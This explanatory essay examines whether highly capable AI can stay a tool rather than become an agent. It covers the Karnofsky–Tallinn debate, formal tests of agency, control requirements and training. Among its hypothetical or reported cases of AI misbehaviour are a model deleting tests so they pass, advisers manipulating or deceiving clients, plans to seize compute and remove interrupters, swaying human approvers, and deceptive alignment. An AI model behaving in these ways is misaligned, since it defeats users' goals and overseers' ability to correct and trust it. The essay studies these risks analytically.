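# Whether a highly capable AI can be treated as a tool rather than an autonomous agent, whoever develops it

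## The question and its terms

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a tool is a system that produces information or performs a limited task for a person, without pursuing outcomes of its own. An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes they lead to, and would choose differently if they led to different outcomes. A route planner is a tool. A program that trades shares by itself, choosing whichever trade it predicts will most increase its balance, is an agent, though a narrow one.

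Some people use the distinction to argue that if developers design and train a system as a tool, people will control it however capable it becomes. Others reply that a sufficiently capable system will act as an agent whatever its developer intended. On this view, whether anyone can control the system matters more than who builds it or whether they publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Some people accept parts of both positions. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, writes that he wants AI to remain a human tool. But he does not expect good design alone to ensure this, and he asks developers not to build the most powerful general systems at all.

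### Karnofsky's proposal

Much of the debate goes back to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute held that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, would probably have a utility function, meaning a numerical score over outcomes, and would reshape the world to maximise it. The outcome would therefore depend on giving the machine the right function. Karnofsky discussed this by telephone and email in May and June with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who thought the Institute's work important. They published the exchange as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky asked why such a machine should act at all. He argued that if programmers can make a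 computer calculate what would follow from each possible action, they can make it report the result and stop.

His model was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route changes the settings and gets another. The program does not drive the car. In an email of 18 May Karnofsky sketched an AGI on the same pattern in a few lines of pseudocode. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function *U*. It goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts the outcome *f*(*a*, *D*) of each action *a* from a fixed body of data *D*, and keeps the action with the highest score:

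*a*\* = the action *a* that maximises *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*))

The last line of the program reports *a*\* to the user.

Karnofsky's 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* presented the idea to a wider audience as two procedures, each with two steps. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation in a form the user can follow, including the likely intermediate results and the other high-scoring options, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything. A tool could misread a question and rank a poor option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user deliberately. He also distinguished a tool from an oracle, a system that only answers questions, because writers on oracles usually pictured an agent with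 its own goals that people had either confined or designed to want to answer.

He claimed that an AGI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than one in agent mode, and that tool mode ought to be the "default picture" of how AGI will work. In support of the second claim, he pointed out that practically all existing software can run as a tool and usually does. He also tentatively suggested that intelligence seems inherently to involve listing and scoring actions before carrying any out, so programmers who can separate those steps can leave out the execution. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and judged the objection about tools incorrect, but granted that the Institute had not written a clear answer to it.

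Some of the people Karnofsky had talked to objected that a tool would have to act in the world to collect data. He answered that the tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. He added that people could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This concession lets autonomy (how far a system acts without a person approving each step) grow gradually while everyone still calls the system a tool. Karnofsky also addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. He replied that the remedy was security against reckless builders, who would ignore any theory of friendly goals.

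Tallinn doubted two parts of the program: the prediction function *f* in the middle and the report at the end. He called *f* a rug for sweeping the problems under. In his view, it would need general intelligence itself to predict well enough, and nobody had shown that its calculations would be free of side effects. He thought the report would be very easy to replace with a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor and carries out the answers. His example was a loop that asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

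Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was "probably though not definitely" trivial, but expected people not to connect the system to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a reporting system, have no side effects, and never be used to create an AGI of another kind. He put Karnofsky's figure at over 99%, and Karnofsky said this summary was inexact but perhaps close enough. By then Karnofsky thought they differed more over how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a system than over computer science. That seems right, and it is awkward for the tool position, because a safety case that began with the structure of a program had come to depend partly on people using it with restraint.

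Other critics soon responded to the essay. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that safety would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the tool's summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute and the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote longer replies.

### How developers make a model and put it to work

Neither man was describing the systems that companies now sell. Karnofsky expected people to work out how human prediction works and implement it on better hardware, and he found it hard to imagine trial and error producing a general intelligence. Dario Amodei, who joined the 2011 call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the most likely outcome was that the Institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what happened. Developers today train the prediction function, usually in three stages, rather than writing it themselves.

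The first is prediction of text. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and computes the probability that the model assigns to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. It then adjusts every weight slightly to raise this probability, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more, as if continuing an exam paper.

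In the next stage, instruction training, people write example requests with good answers, and the developers train the model further on these. People or other models also compare different answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred kind more likely. When a company says it has trained its model to be a helpful tool, it is largely referring to this stage.

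The third stage is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For example, the model might make many attempts to fix a faulty computer program, with automatic tests scoring each one. Often the score is for the result of the whole task, which may take hundreds of steps, so training also reinforces successful methods that no developer foresaw or would have approved. A large part of the dispute is about whether this produces a system that chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes.

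After all three stages, the model still only produces text. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions. It sends the model a description of the task and a list of available commands, such as searching the web or editing a file. The model outputs a command in an agreed format, and the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. A scaffold can wait for a person to approve every command or run them all without approval. The weights are the same in both cases, so autonomy is a property of the deployment and is, by itself, only weak evidence about whether the system has goals.

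The scaffold closely resembles Tallinn's master program, and companies now routinely build such loops. Part of Karnofsky's separation still holds, because removing the loop leaves a program that only displays text. But he also imagined an explicit list of actions with visible scores, and hoped that people could inspect the reasoning without fear of being misled. Programmers write no such list into a language model, and researchers can read only part of what its weights compute. The model may state reasons for an answer, but those reasons are more output from the same network, and somebody has to check that they match the computation that produced the answer.

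### What control consists of

The original claim is that people will *control* such a system, so "control" also needs a definition. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) sets five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand what the system is doing and why (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), set limits that it stays within (behavioural boundaries), reverse a particular decision (decision override), and stop it altogether (emergency shutdown).

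A route planner easily qualifies as a tool. The user sees the route on a map and can enter a new destination, ignore the advice or close the program, which cannot steer the car. The user can do all this without the program's cooperation. Controlling an agent may require its cooperation, because the prospect of being corrected or stopped can affect the agent's choices. Shutdown is the clearest example. AI companies are already building emergency stop mechanisms, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

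An older scheme, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), instead distinguishes three human capabilities: comprehension, instruction and control. It uses "control" only for the ability to keep or regain control of a situation when people cannot understand or instruct the system by the normal means. Shutting the system down counts as control because it overrides every other instruction. A system's record of following instructions under normal conditions does not prove that people could stop it when something goes wrong. This report uses "controllability" more broadly, to cover all five of Aguirre's properties.

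Control also differs from alignment, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes, roughly, as making sure that artificial agents want what people want them to want. People might be able to stop a badly aligned system but not a well-aligned one. Aguirre argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, even if they had aligned it perfectly. Being a tool is also different from being controllable. An agent with modest abilities may satisfy all five conditions, while a tool whose workings nobody understands fails the first.

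### Intention, behaviour and harm

People who argue about whether AI is "just a tool" often confuse three separate questions: what the developer intended, what the system does, and whom it harms or serves. Suppose a company trains a model as an assistant for programmers, and the model, told to make a set of tests pass, deletes the tests. The company sincerely intended to make a tool, but that does not change what the model did. Researchers would have to vary the conditions to find out whether the model was pursuing an outcome or had crudely misread the request. The harm depends on who is affected and how soon they notice. A user who notices at once loses a minute, while a hospital that relies on the untested program may suffer much greater harm.

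In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, which requires no malice or craving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system managing a company's supply chain, which might gather resources and keep its options open simply because doing so is effective. The paper treats a person's use of AI to gain power as a separate concern. Harm can also come from plain error, as when a tool ranks the wrong option first and its user acts on it.

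Karnofsky told Tallinn that his imagined tool-mode system would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a human using it to gain control of the world than about the system getting loose, and he thought it safe only with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. So even if he was right about the design, saying that people will control the system doesn't settle which people will. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma: a misaligned AGI might take over, while an AGI that some humans do control would give them an unprecedented concentration of power. Evidence that a system obeys its user is therefore evidence against misalignment, but not evidence that the system is safe regardless of who uses it.

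Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none can replace the others. An argument shows what follows from its premises, but not whether those premises, such as a claim about what training strengthens, hold for any actual system. A proof is firmer, but only for the mathematical object it describes. In a comment that Karnofsky quotes, Wei Dai feared that people would accept a design as safe and later find a mistake in the proof or in its formal notion of safety, as still happens in cryptography. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. A single clear result is enough to establish that a behaviour is possible, but it is harder to infer from a staged test how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Incidents happen outside such tests, but reports of them seldom give the number of uneventful runs, and the company concerned often wrote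 the report. Usage data can supply that number and show how much autonomy people actually grant, though only for present systems and users. Surveys of researchers measure opinion, which is useful where direct evidence is thin but may be wrong in the same direction across a whole field.

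## How tools and agents are told apart

Researchers use several tests to decide whether a system is a tool or an agent, and the tests give conflicting results. Four examples illustrate this: a thermostat, a route planner, a chatbot that only answers in text, and a coding agent (a language model in a scaffold that lets it edit files and run commands until it completes a task).

### Whether the system acts

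Under Karnofsky's test, which is the simplest, a tool reports the best action and an agent executes it. Anyone can apply the test by looking at what the system is connected to. It classifies the route planner and the chatbot as tools and the coding agent as an agent. But it also classifies the thermostat as an agent, because the thermostat turns on the heating without anyone's approval. So the test identifies a real difference in what systems are connected to, but that difference is hardly what worries people about advanced AI.

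The distinction between tool and agent also becomes less clear when people act on a report without checking it. If a driver follows every instruction from a navigation program, the car takes the same route as if the program had steered, even though he could refuse. And if most drivers in a town trust the same program, its forecast that a road will be clear helps to fill that road. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as "performative prediction", in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. A predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose forecasts that make themselves true. It would then be steering events even though it only makes reports.

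### What best explains the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked instead at how an observer explains a system. From the physical stance, the observer predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would serve its desires, given the beliefs and desires it is supposed to have. On Dennett's view, attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict what the system does.

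Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer works out how probable the behaviour would be on each kind of description, averaging over many possible rules (*D*) and many possible goals (*G*). If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives:

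P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid that held four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move was determined by the previous move and the kind of square in front. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions were strongly favoured. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions were favoured by odds of about 940 to 1. They were also favoured when it took 66 steps to make a journey that needed only 36, so an agent can be recognisable even when it is clumsy.

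In the most instructive run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. For the same movements, the agent description was far more probable than the device description if the observer allowed for a change of goal, but less probable if the observer assumed a single fixed goal.

The thermostat is the borderline case of the four, because a mechanical description ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating") is about as simple as a description of its goal ("keep the room near the setting"). Orseau and colleagues give a contrasting example of a trained network, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but anyone can predict a good deal of its behavior from "it wants to win". The coding agent is similar, and its goal is to pass the tests.

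The route planner also counts as an agent under this test, since "it wants to show the fastest route" predicts the display better than most people could from the code. Orseau and colleagues deliberately leave out Dennett's design stance, in which the observer predicts what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do. With only two categories, a complicated tool that works well will tend to look like an agent.

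Some researchers accept this and study "as-if" agency. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that simple systems such as thermostats deserve study even if sceptics are right that they lack something essential. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) casts doubt on whether agents can be separated from non-agents, even in principle, by asking if their behaviour is optimal for some task, since an observer can usually interpret one system as an agent in many ways. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, still distinguish agents from reasoners, which only infer something hidden from their inputs, without acting or pursuing a goal. A pure forecaster would count as a reasoner. It is less clear that a chatbot would, because its developers have trained it to produce replies that people prefer.

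### What causes the behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

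They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter then changes the world and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

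| World | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Ice reverses the mouse's step 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

If the mouse switches to going left after either change, its choice depends on where the choice leads, and it counts as an agent. If it keeps going right, it was only following a habit that happened to work. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse's goal is. If the mouse now gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and changes to the ice no longer alter its choice, then its position was a means to the cheese and not the goal.

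An existing thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Likewise, they hold that a trained reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, while the training process is, because retraining in a changed world would produce a different policy. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A developer's claim to have trained a tool therefore has to cover the training as well as the finished product.

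One way to test the route planner is to imagine that drivers always take the last route on its list. A system that aimed at short journeys would then list the best route last. An ordinary planner would still list it first, so it is a tool by this definition. The same test works on a chatbot. If a user said that she always does the opposite of what she is told, a chatbot that only reports would give its usual answer, while one that chose its words for their effect on her would recommend the option it rated lower.

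Frozen weights are weaker evidence against agency in language models than in older systems. A coding agent can read that the usual test command no longer works and try another without retraining. This looks like adaptation to changed consequences, but an experimenter would have to vary many consequences to rule out a learned habit of responding to error messages.

Kenton and colleagues also show that the causal test can detect goal-directed influence in a system that only displays content. Critics of content recommenders worry that they nudge users towards extreme views because the clicks of users with such views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that changing users' opinions would not increase its reward. But if the developers built that model from past clicks, a change in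 how people respond to content would alter the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The causal test would then classify the system as influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though it is only a tool by Karnofsky's test.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Several authors treat agency as a matter of degree. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, base it on three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and they argue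 that removing any one greatly reduces the risk.

By these measures, the thermostat has one affordance, a crude preference about temperature and almost no intelligence. The route planner computes well in a narrow field but can only display the result. The coding agent has a good deal of all three. The chatbot is harder to classify. LawZero holds that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals relative to that text, but that instruction training, reinforcement learning or a scaffold can easily give it some. Even plain prediction can produce agent-like behaviour by imitation, because the people who wrote the text were agents. LawZero is trying to build a system with high intelligence and as few affordances and goals as possible.

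Aguirre also uses three dimensions in *Keep the Future Human*: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). He argues that power and risk are greatest when all three are high, a combination he thought only humans had when he wrote. He includes planning and self-direction under autonomy and doesn't treat goals as a separate dimension. This makes it harder to describe a system that has goals but needs permission for everything it does.

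Published scales of autonomy mostly describe the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs every action, at level 2 a collaborator who shares the work, and at level 3 a consultant whom the system asks for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the system asks only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

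Feng and colleagues put existing research systems at level 5, including The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning research. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. These claims probably do not conflict, because one scale in the compendium reserves "full autonomy" for a system that can do *all* tasks without oversight, which also requires generality.

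Neither version covers how much damage a system could do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second scale for that, running from drafting text from supplied material to making payments and other changes that are hard to undo. They call this scale "agency", but it is close to what LawZero calls affordances. They also point out that an irreversible action remains irreversible even if a person approves it.

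### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to quantify goal-directedness, the feature of agents that is hardest to observe. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows Dennett in treating a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict the system's decisions.

The calculation begins with a possible goal, written as a score over outcomes. A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because agents differ in competence. So for each level of success that a system could have, the researchers construct the most random behaviour that reaches that level. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids building in further assumptions.) They then find which of these models, *q*, best predicts the real system and subtract how well blind guessing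 would have done:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

*d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observed before making it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between the two sides gives ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

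A near-zero score doesn't prove that a system is a tool, because the score measures evidence of a goal and can be low for reasons unrelated to the system's aims. In an experiment on a small grid, the score of the best policies fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. The score may also be low because the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. A score can be misleadingly high, too. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score if researchers take its own outputs as the goal, so scoring a chatbot on the text it produces would reveal very little. For a coding agent, they would have to choose a more distant outcome, such as whether the tests pass, and run different behaviours in the same environment.

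*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that there is a more basic difficulty, because the same behaviour may fit several goals. A mouse running through a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its route may be the same in each case. This is a serious problem for safety work, since two goals that produce the same behaviour in every test may produce different behaviour later. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can solve it by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and had another program try to tell from the weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. However, the networks were simple classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about large models or about methods that examine a network's activity while it runs.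 Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that an observer has to make a prior choice to settle whether a system meets each condition of a standard account of agency. On that account, an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues also accept. An observer can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so some further principle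 has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on which changes the observer counts. Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that it makes no sense to measure agency without one.

They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument seems largely right about the word "agent", but it affects the practical question of whether people can control a system less than one might expect. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but whether two cars collide does not. Someone who asks whether people can control a system has already made most of the choices that a frame of reference requires. The boundary goes around whatever people would have to switch off, and the goals that matter are those that would lead the system to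 resist. The argument does rule out calling a system "just a tool" without saying which parts of it, and which outcomes, the claim covers.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose payments keep failing in an online shop, and its owner could use the same language model, with identical weights, in any of three ways to fix them. As a question answerer, the model reads code that a programmer pastes in and suggests a correction. As an assistant needing approval, it edits and tests a copy of the site, then waits for the programmer to agree before it changes the live one. As an unattended agent, it works overnight on the live site with instructions to get payments working.

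| Test | Question answerer | Assistant needing approval | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it execute actions? | No | On the copy; on the live site after approval | Yes |
| User's role (five-level scale) | Operator (1) | Approver (4) | Observer (5) |
| Affordances | Text only | Live site, behind a check | Live site |
| Intelligence of the model | Same | Same | Same |
| Does a goal best explain its behaviour? | Little behaviour to judge by | More to judge by | Most to judge by |
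| Would it choose differently if the consequences changed? | Needs an experiment | Needs an experiment | Needs an experiment |

The results of the action, autonomy and affordance tests change completely, and the owner can change them back by altering the scaffold. The result of the explanatory test changes more subtly. One suggested correction fits many descriptions, but after a night of commands an observer has hundreds of decisions to explain, so the evidence for a goal may grow even if the model's tendencies stay the same.

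The causal test may give the same result for the question answerer. If the model selects outputs for their results, it may still do so when it can act only through the programmer. Approval also gives such a system something new to take into account. Kenton and colleagues analyse a case in which a person can override an agent's decisions, and find that the agent's best way of choosing generally depends on how the overriding works. In the shop, a reassuring description of a risky change might persuade the programmer to approve it. Approval is a strong safeguard against unintentional mistakes but a weaker one against a model that adapts to its reviewer.

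### Margaryan against Harari

People who argue publicly about whether AI is a tool or an agent seldom distinguish these tests. The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from people. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, quotes Harari and calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant.

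Her definition of agency is more demanding than any of the formal tests. An agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and she holds that machines currently cannot do these things. She rejects the picture of AI as a competitor, which she thinks moves agency from ordinary people to machines, or more accurately to those who design and control the machines. She also rejects the friendlier picture of AI as a collaborator, citing critics who say that real collaboration needs partners capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility. She thinks AI should be an advanced tool, firmly under human control and serving purposes that people set.

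Much of Margaryan's argument is compatible with much of Harari's. A coding agent that selects its own steps makes decisions in his sense but fails her test of self-reflection. She makes a good point about responsibility, because a company that blames "the AI" for a harmful decision is hiding the people who chose to deploy it. But responsibility and control are separate. The shop's owner is responsible for what the unattended agent does overnight, whether or not she can stop it. When Margaryan writes that AI *should* remain under human control, she is stating an aim, and her definition of agency gives no reason to think people will achieve it. Harari's conclusion also has a gap, since a system can make decisions and still stop when told to.

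## Arguments that a capable tool will behave as an agent

People who expect a capable tool to behave as an agent give four main arguments, based on the planning that a useful tool has to do, what training leaves undetermined, subgoals that help with almost any goal, and competition. Only the argument from competition depends on anyone setting out to build an agent.

### Planning inside the tool

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky objected that "it only shows you plans" is a description in English that doesn't specify what the program computes. Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through every possible action and keeps the one with the highest score. Google Maps can't do that because there are too many routes. A programmer would use a search method such as A*, which extends the most promising partial routes first, or a faster variant that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best.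 The answer then depends on both the scoring function and which solutions the search reaches.

On harder problems, more of the work is searching for a solution. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, yet according to Yudkowsky, researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. A tool that could outdo people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own software. It would contain a process that sets intermediate aims, tries approaches and drops the ones that fail.

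In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how software that searches for solutions might become dangerous, in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A programmer gives the software a test for success, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. If the software can also plan its own search, it may find a plan that passes the test but begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. Bostrom thought it would then be better to design the system as an agent from the start, so that the programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its output.

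His story also requires the search process to have some way to carry out its plan. A search confined to one computer with a fixed amount of processing time could rank that plan highly and still be unable to carry it out, and the plan would go to the user first.

The user might not recognise the danger. Yudkowsky pointed out that producing the report, the last line of Karnofsky's program, is itself a hard problem. The true explanation for a move recommended by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have been a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. Biologists could make the protein and test it, but many plans can't be tested before they are carried out.

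One remedy is to require plans that the user can understand, but the program then has to predict how the user will react to each explanation and choose between explanations on that basis. One participant in the discussion imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and kills himself, which makes the answer accurate and the cure free. If the programmers score how good the outcome is instead of how accurate the answer is, the program may do best by telling useful falsehoods, and if they score the patient's happiness, it may steer him towards drugs. Yudkowsky argued that each repair to the criterion creates a new problem of the same kind, though he did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

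A commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that when a sufficiently advanced AI goes wrong, it hardly matters whether its designers meant it as a tool or an agent, because the faulty mathematics is much the same. But the commenter allowed that there might be some difference in safety, which is a significant concession because Karnofsky had claimed only that a tool would be far safer than an agent.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers face the same difficulty and usually overcome it. Nobody could follow Google Maps by reading its raw calculations, but the map shows a driver what the program predicts and why. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected,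 based only on intuition, that its builders had good displays for that purpose.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a better answer, which is to score the system on the results its advice would have *if* the client followed it. Drexler agrees that a system scored on the actual results of its advice would tend to manipulate its clients. Suppose that plan A is worth 10 to a client who has a 20% chance of following it, that plan B is worth 6 and she has a 90% chance of following it, and that ignored advice is worth nothing. A system scored on actual results gets an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 for recommending A and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for recommending B. It will recommend B, or else describe A misleadingly to raise the 20%. Under Drexler's scoring, A gets 10 and B gets 6, so the system recommends A. It gains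 nothing from persuasion, because its score doesn't depend on whether she follows the advice.

This removes one incentive to mislead, but the client may still follow a bad plan that the system has wrongly rated as good. For plans that people cannot judge unaided, Drexler would have some AI systems propose alternatives and others criticise them. He argues that such systems are unlikely to collude in deceiving people if they are numerous, differ in knowledge and objectives, and mostly cannot observe each other's choices. A company that used copies of one model as both proposer and critic would meet few of these conditions. Drexler also warns that developers competing for customers may end up favouring appealing advice over good advice.

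### What training leaves open

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued mostly about programs whose criterion somebody writes down. Developers who train a model also choose a score, but the score only determines how training changes the weights. Two networks that give the same outputs in every training situation get the same score, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the network's design and starting weights.

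In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues trained small networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a network earned the same score whether it headed for the coin or for the end. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the trained networks still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

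When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common. This fix was easy only because they already knew which two goals they needed to separate. Developers of a general assistant don't have a list of such goals. For example, "give the user a correct answer" and "give an answer that the user will approve of" lead to the same output when the people rating the answers can tell which ones are correct, but can lead to different outputs when they can't. Branwen notes that this has been a serious obstacle in practice, because raters are easily fooled by answers that are fluent but wrong or that lie outside their own knowledge.

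Training searches for weights that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that it might find a network that also searches, by comparing possible outputs against an internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and stress that its objective need not match the score the developers used. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who plan for many other things and use contraception. They suggest that training is more likely to produce mesa-optimisers when the tasks are varied, because a compact search method can then do better than a long list of memorised responses.

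The worst case in their paper is "deceptive alignment". If a network has an objective that extends beyond the current task and can work out that it is in training, its best strategy is to do what the developers want for the time being, so that training does not change its objective. Its training record would look exactly like that of a good tool. The paper argued from theory and did not present an example of such a network.

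Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), replies that what matters is how far the learned values are from the intended ones. Training will never make them match exactly, but people's values also differ from each other, so some difference must be tolerable. Grace thinks the difference could be very small for a system trained on plenty of human examples. She compares this with programs that generate pictures of faces. Someone who wrote down the features of a face from memory might forget the nose, but programs trained on many photographs almost never do. Her reply doesn't cover deceptive alignment, in which a network only pretends to share the intended values, because the difference could then be almost anything.

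Another reply, suggested by Drexler's report, is that planning beyond the task uses computing power, so developers who train hard for both quality and efficiency will tend to remove it. This seems plausible for planning that interferes with the task. It is less convincing for an objective that produces the same behaviour as the task throughout training, since such an objective need not reduce quality or efficiency until the situation changes.

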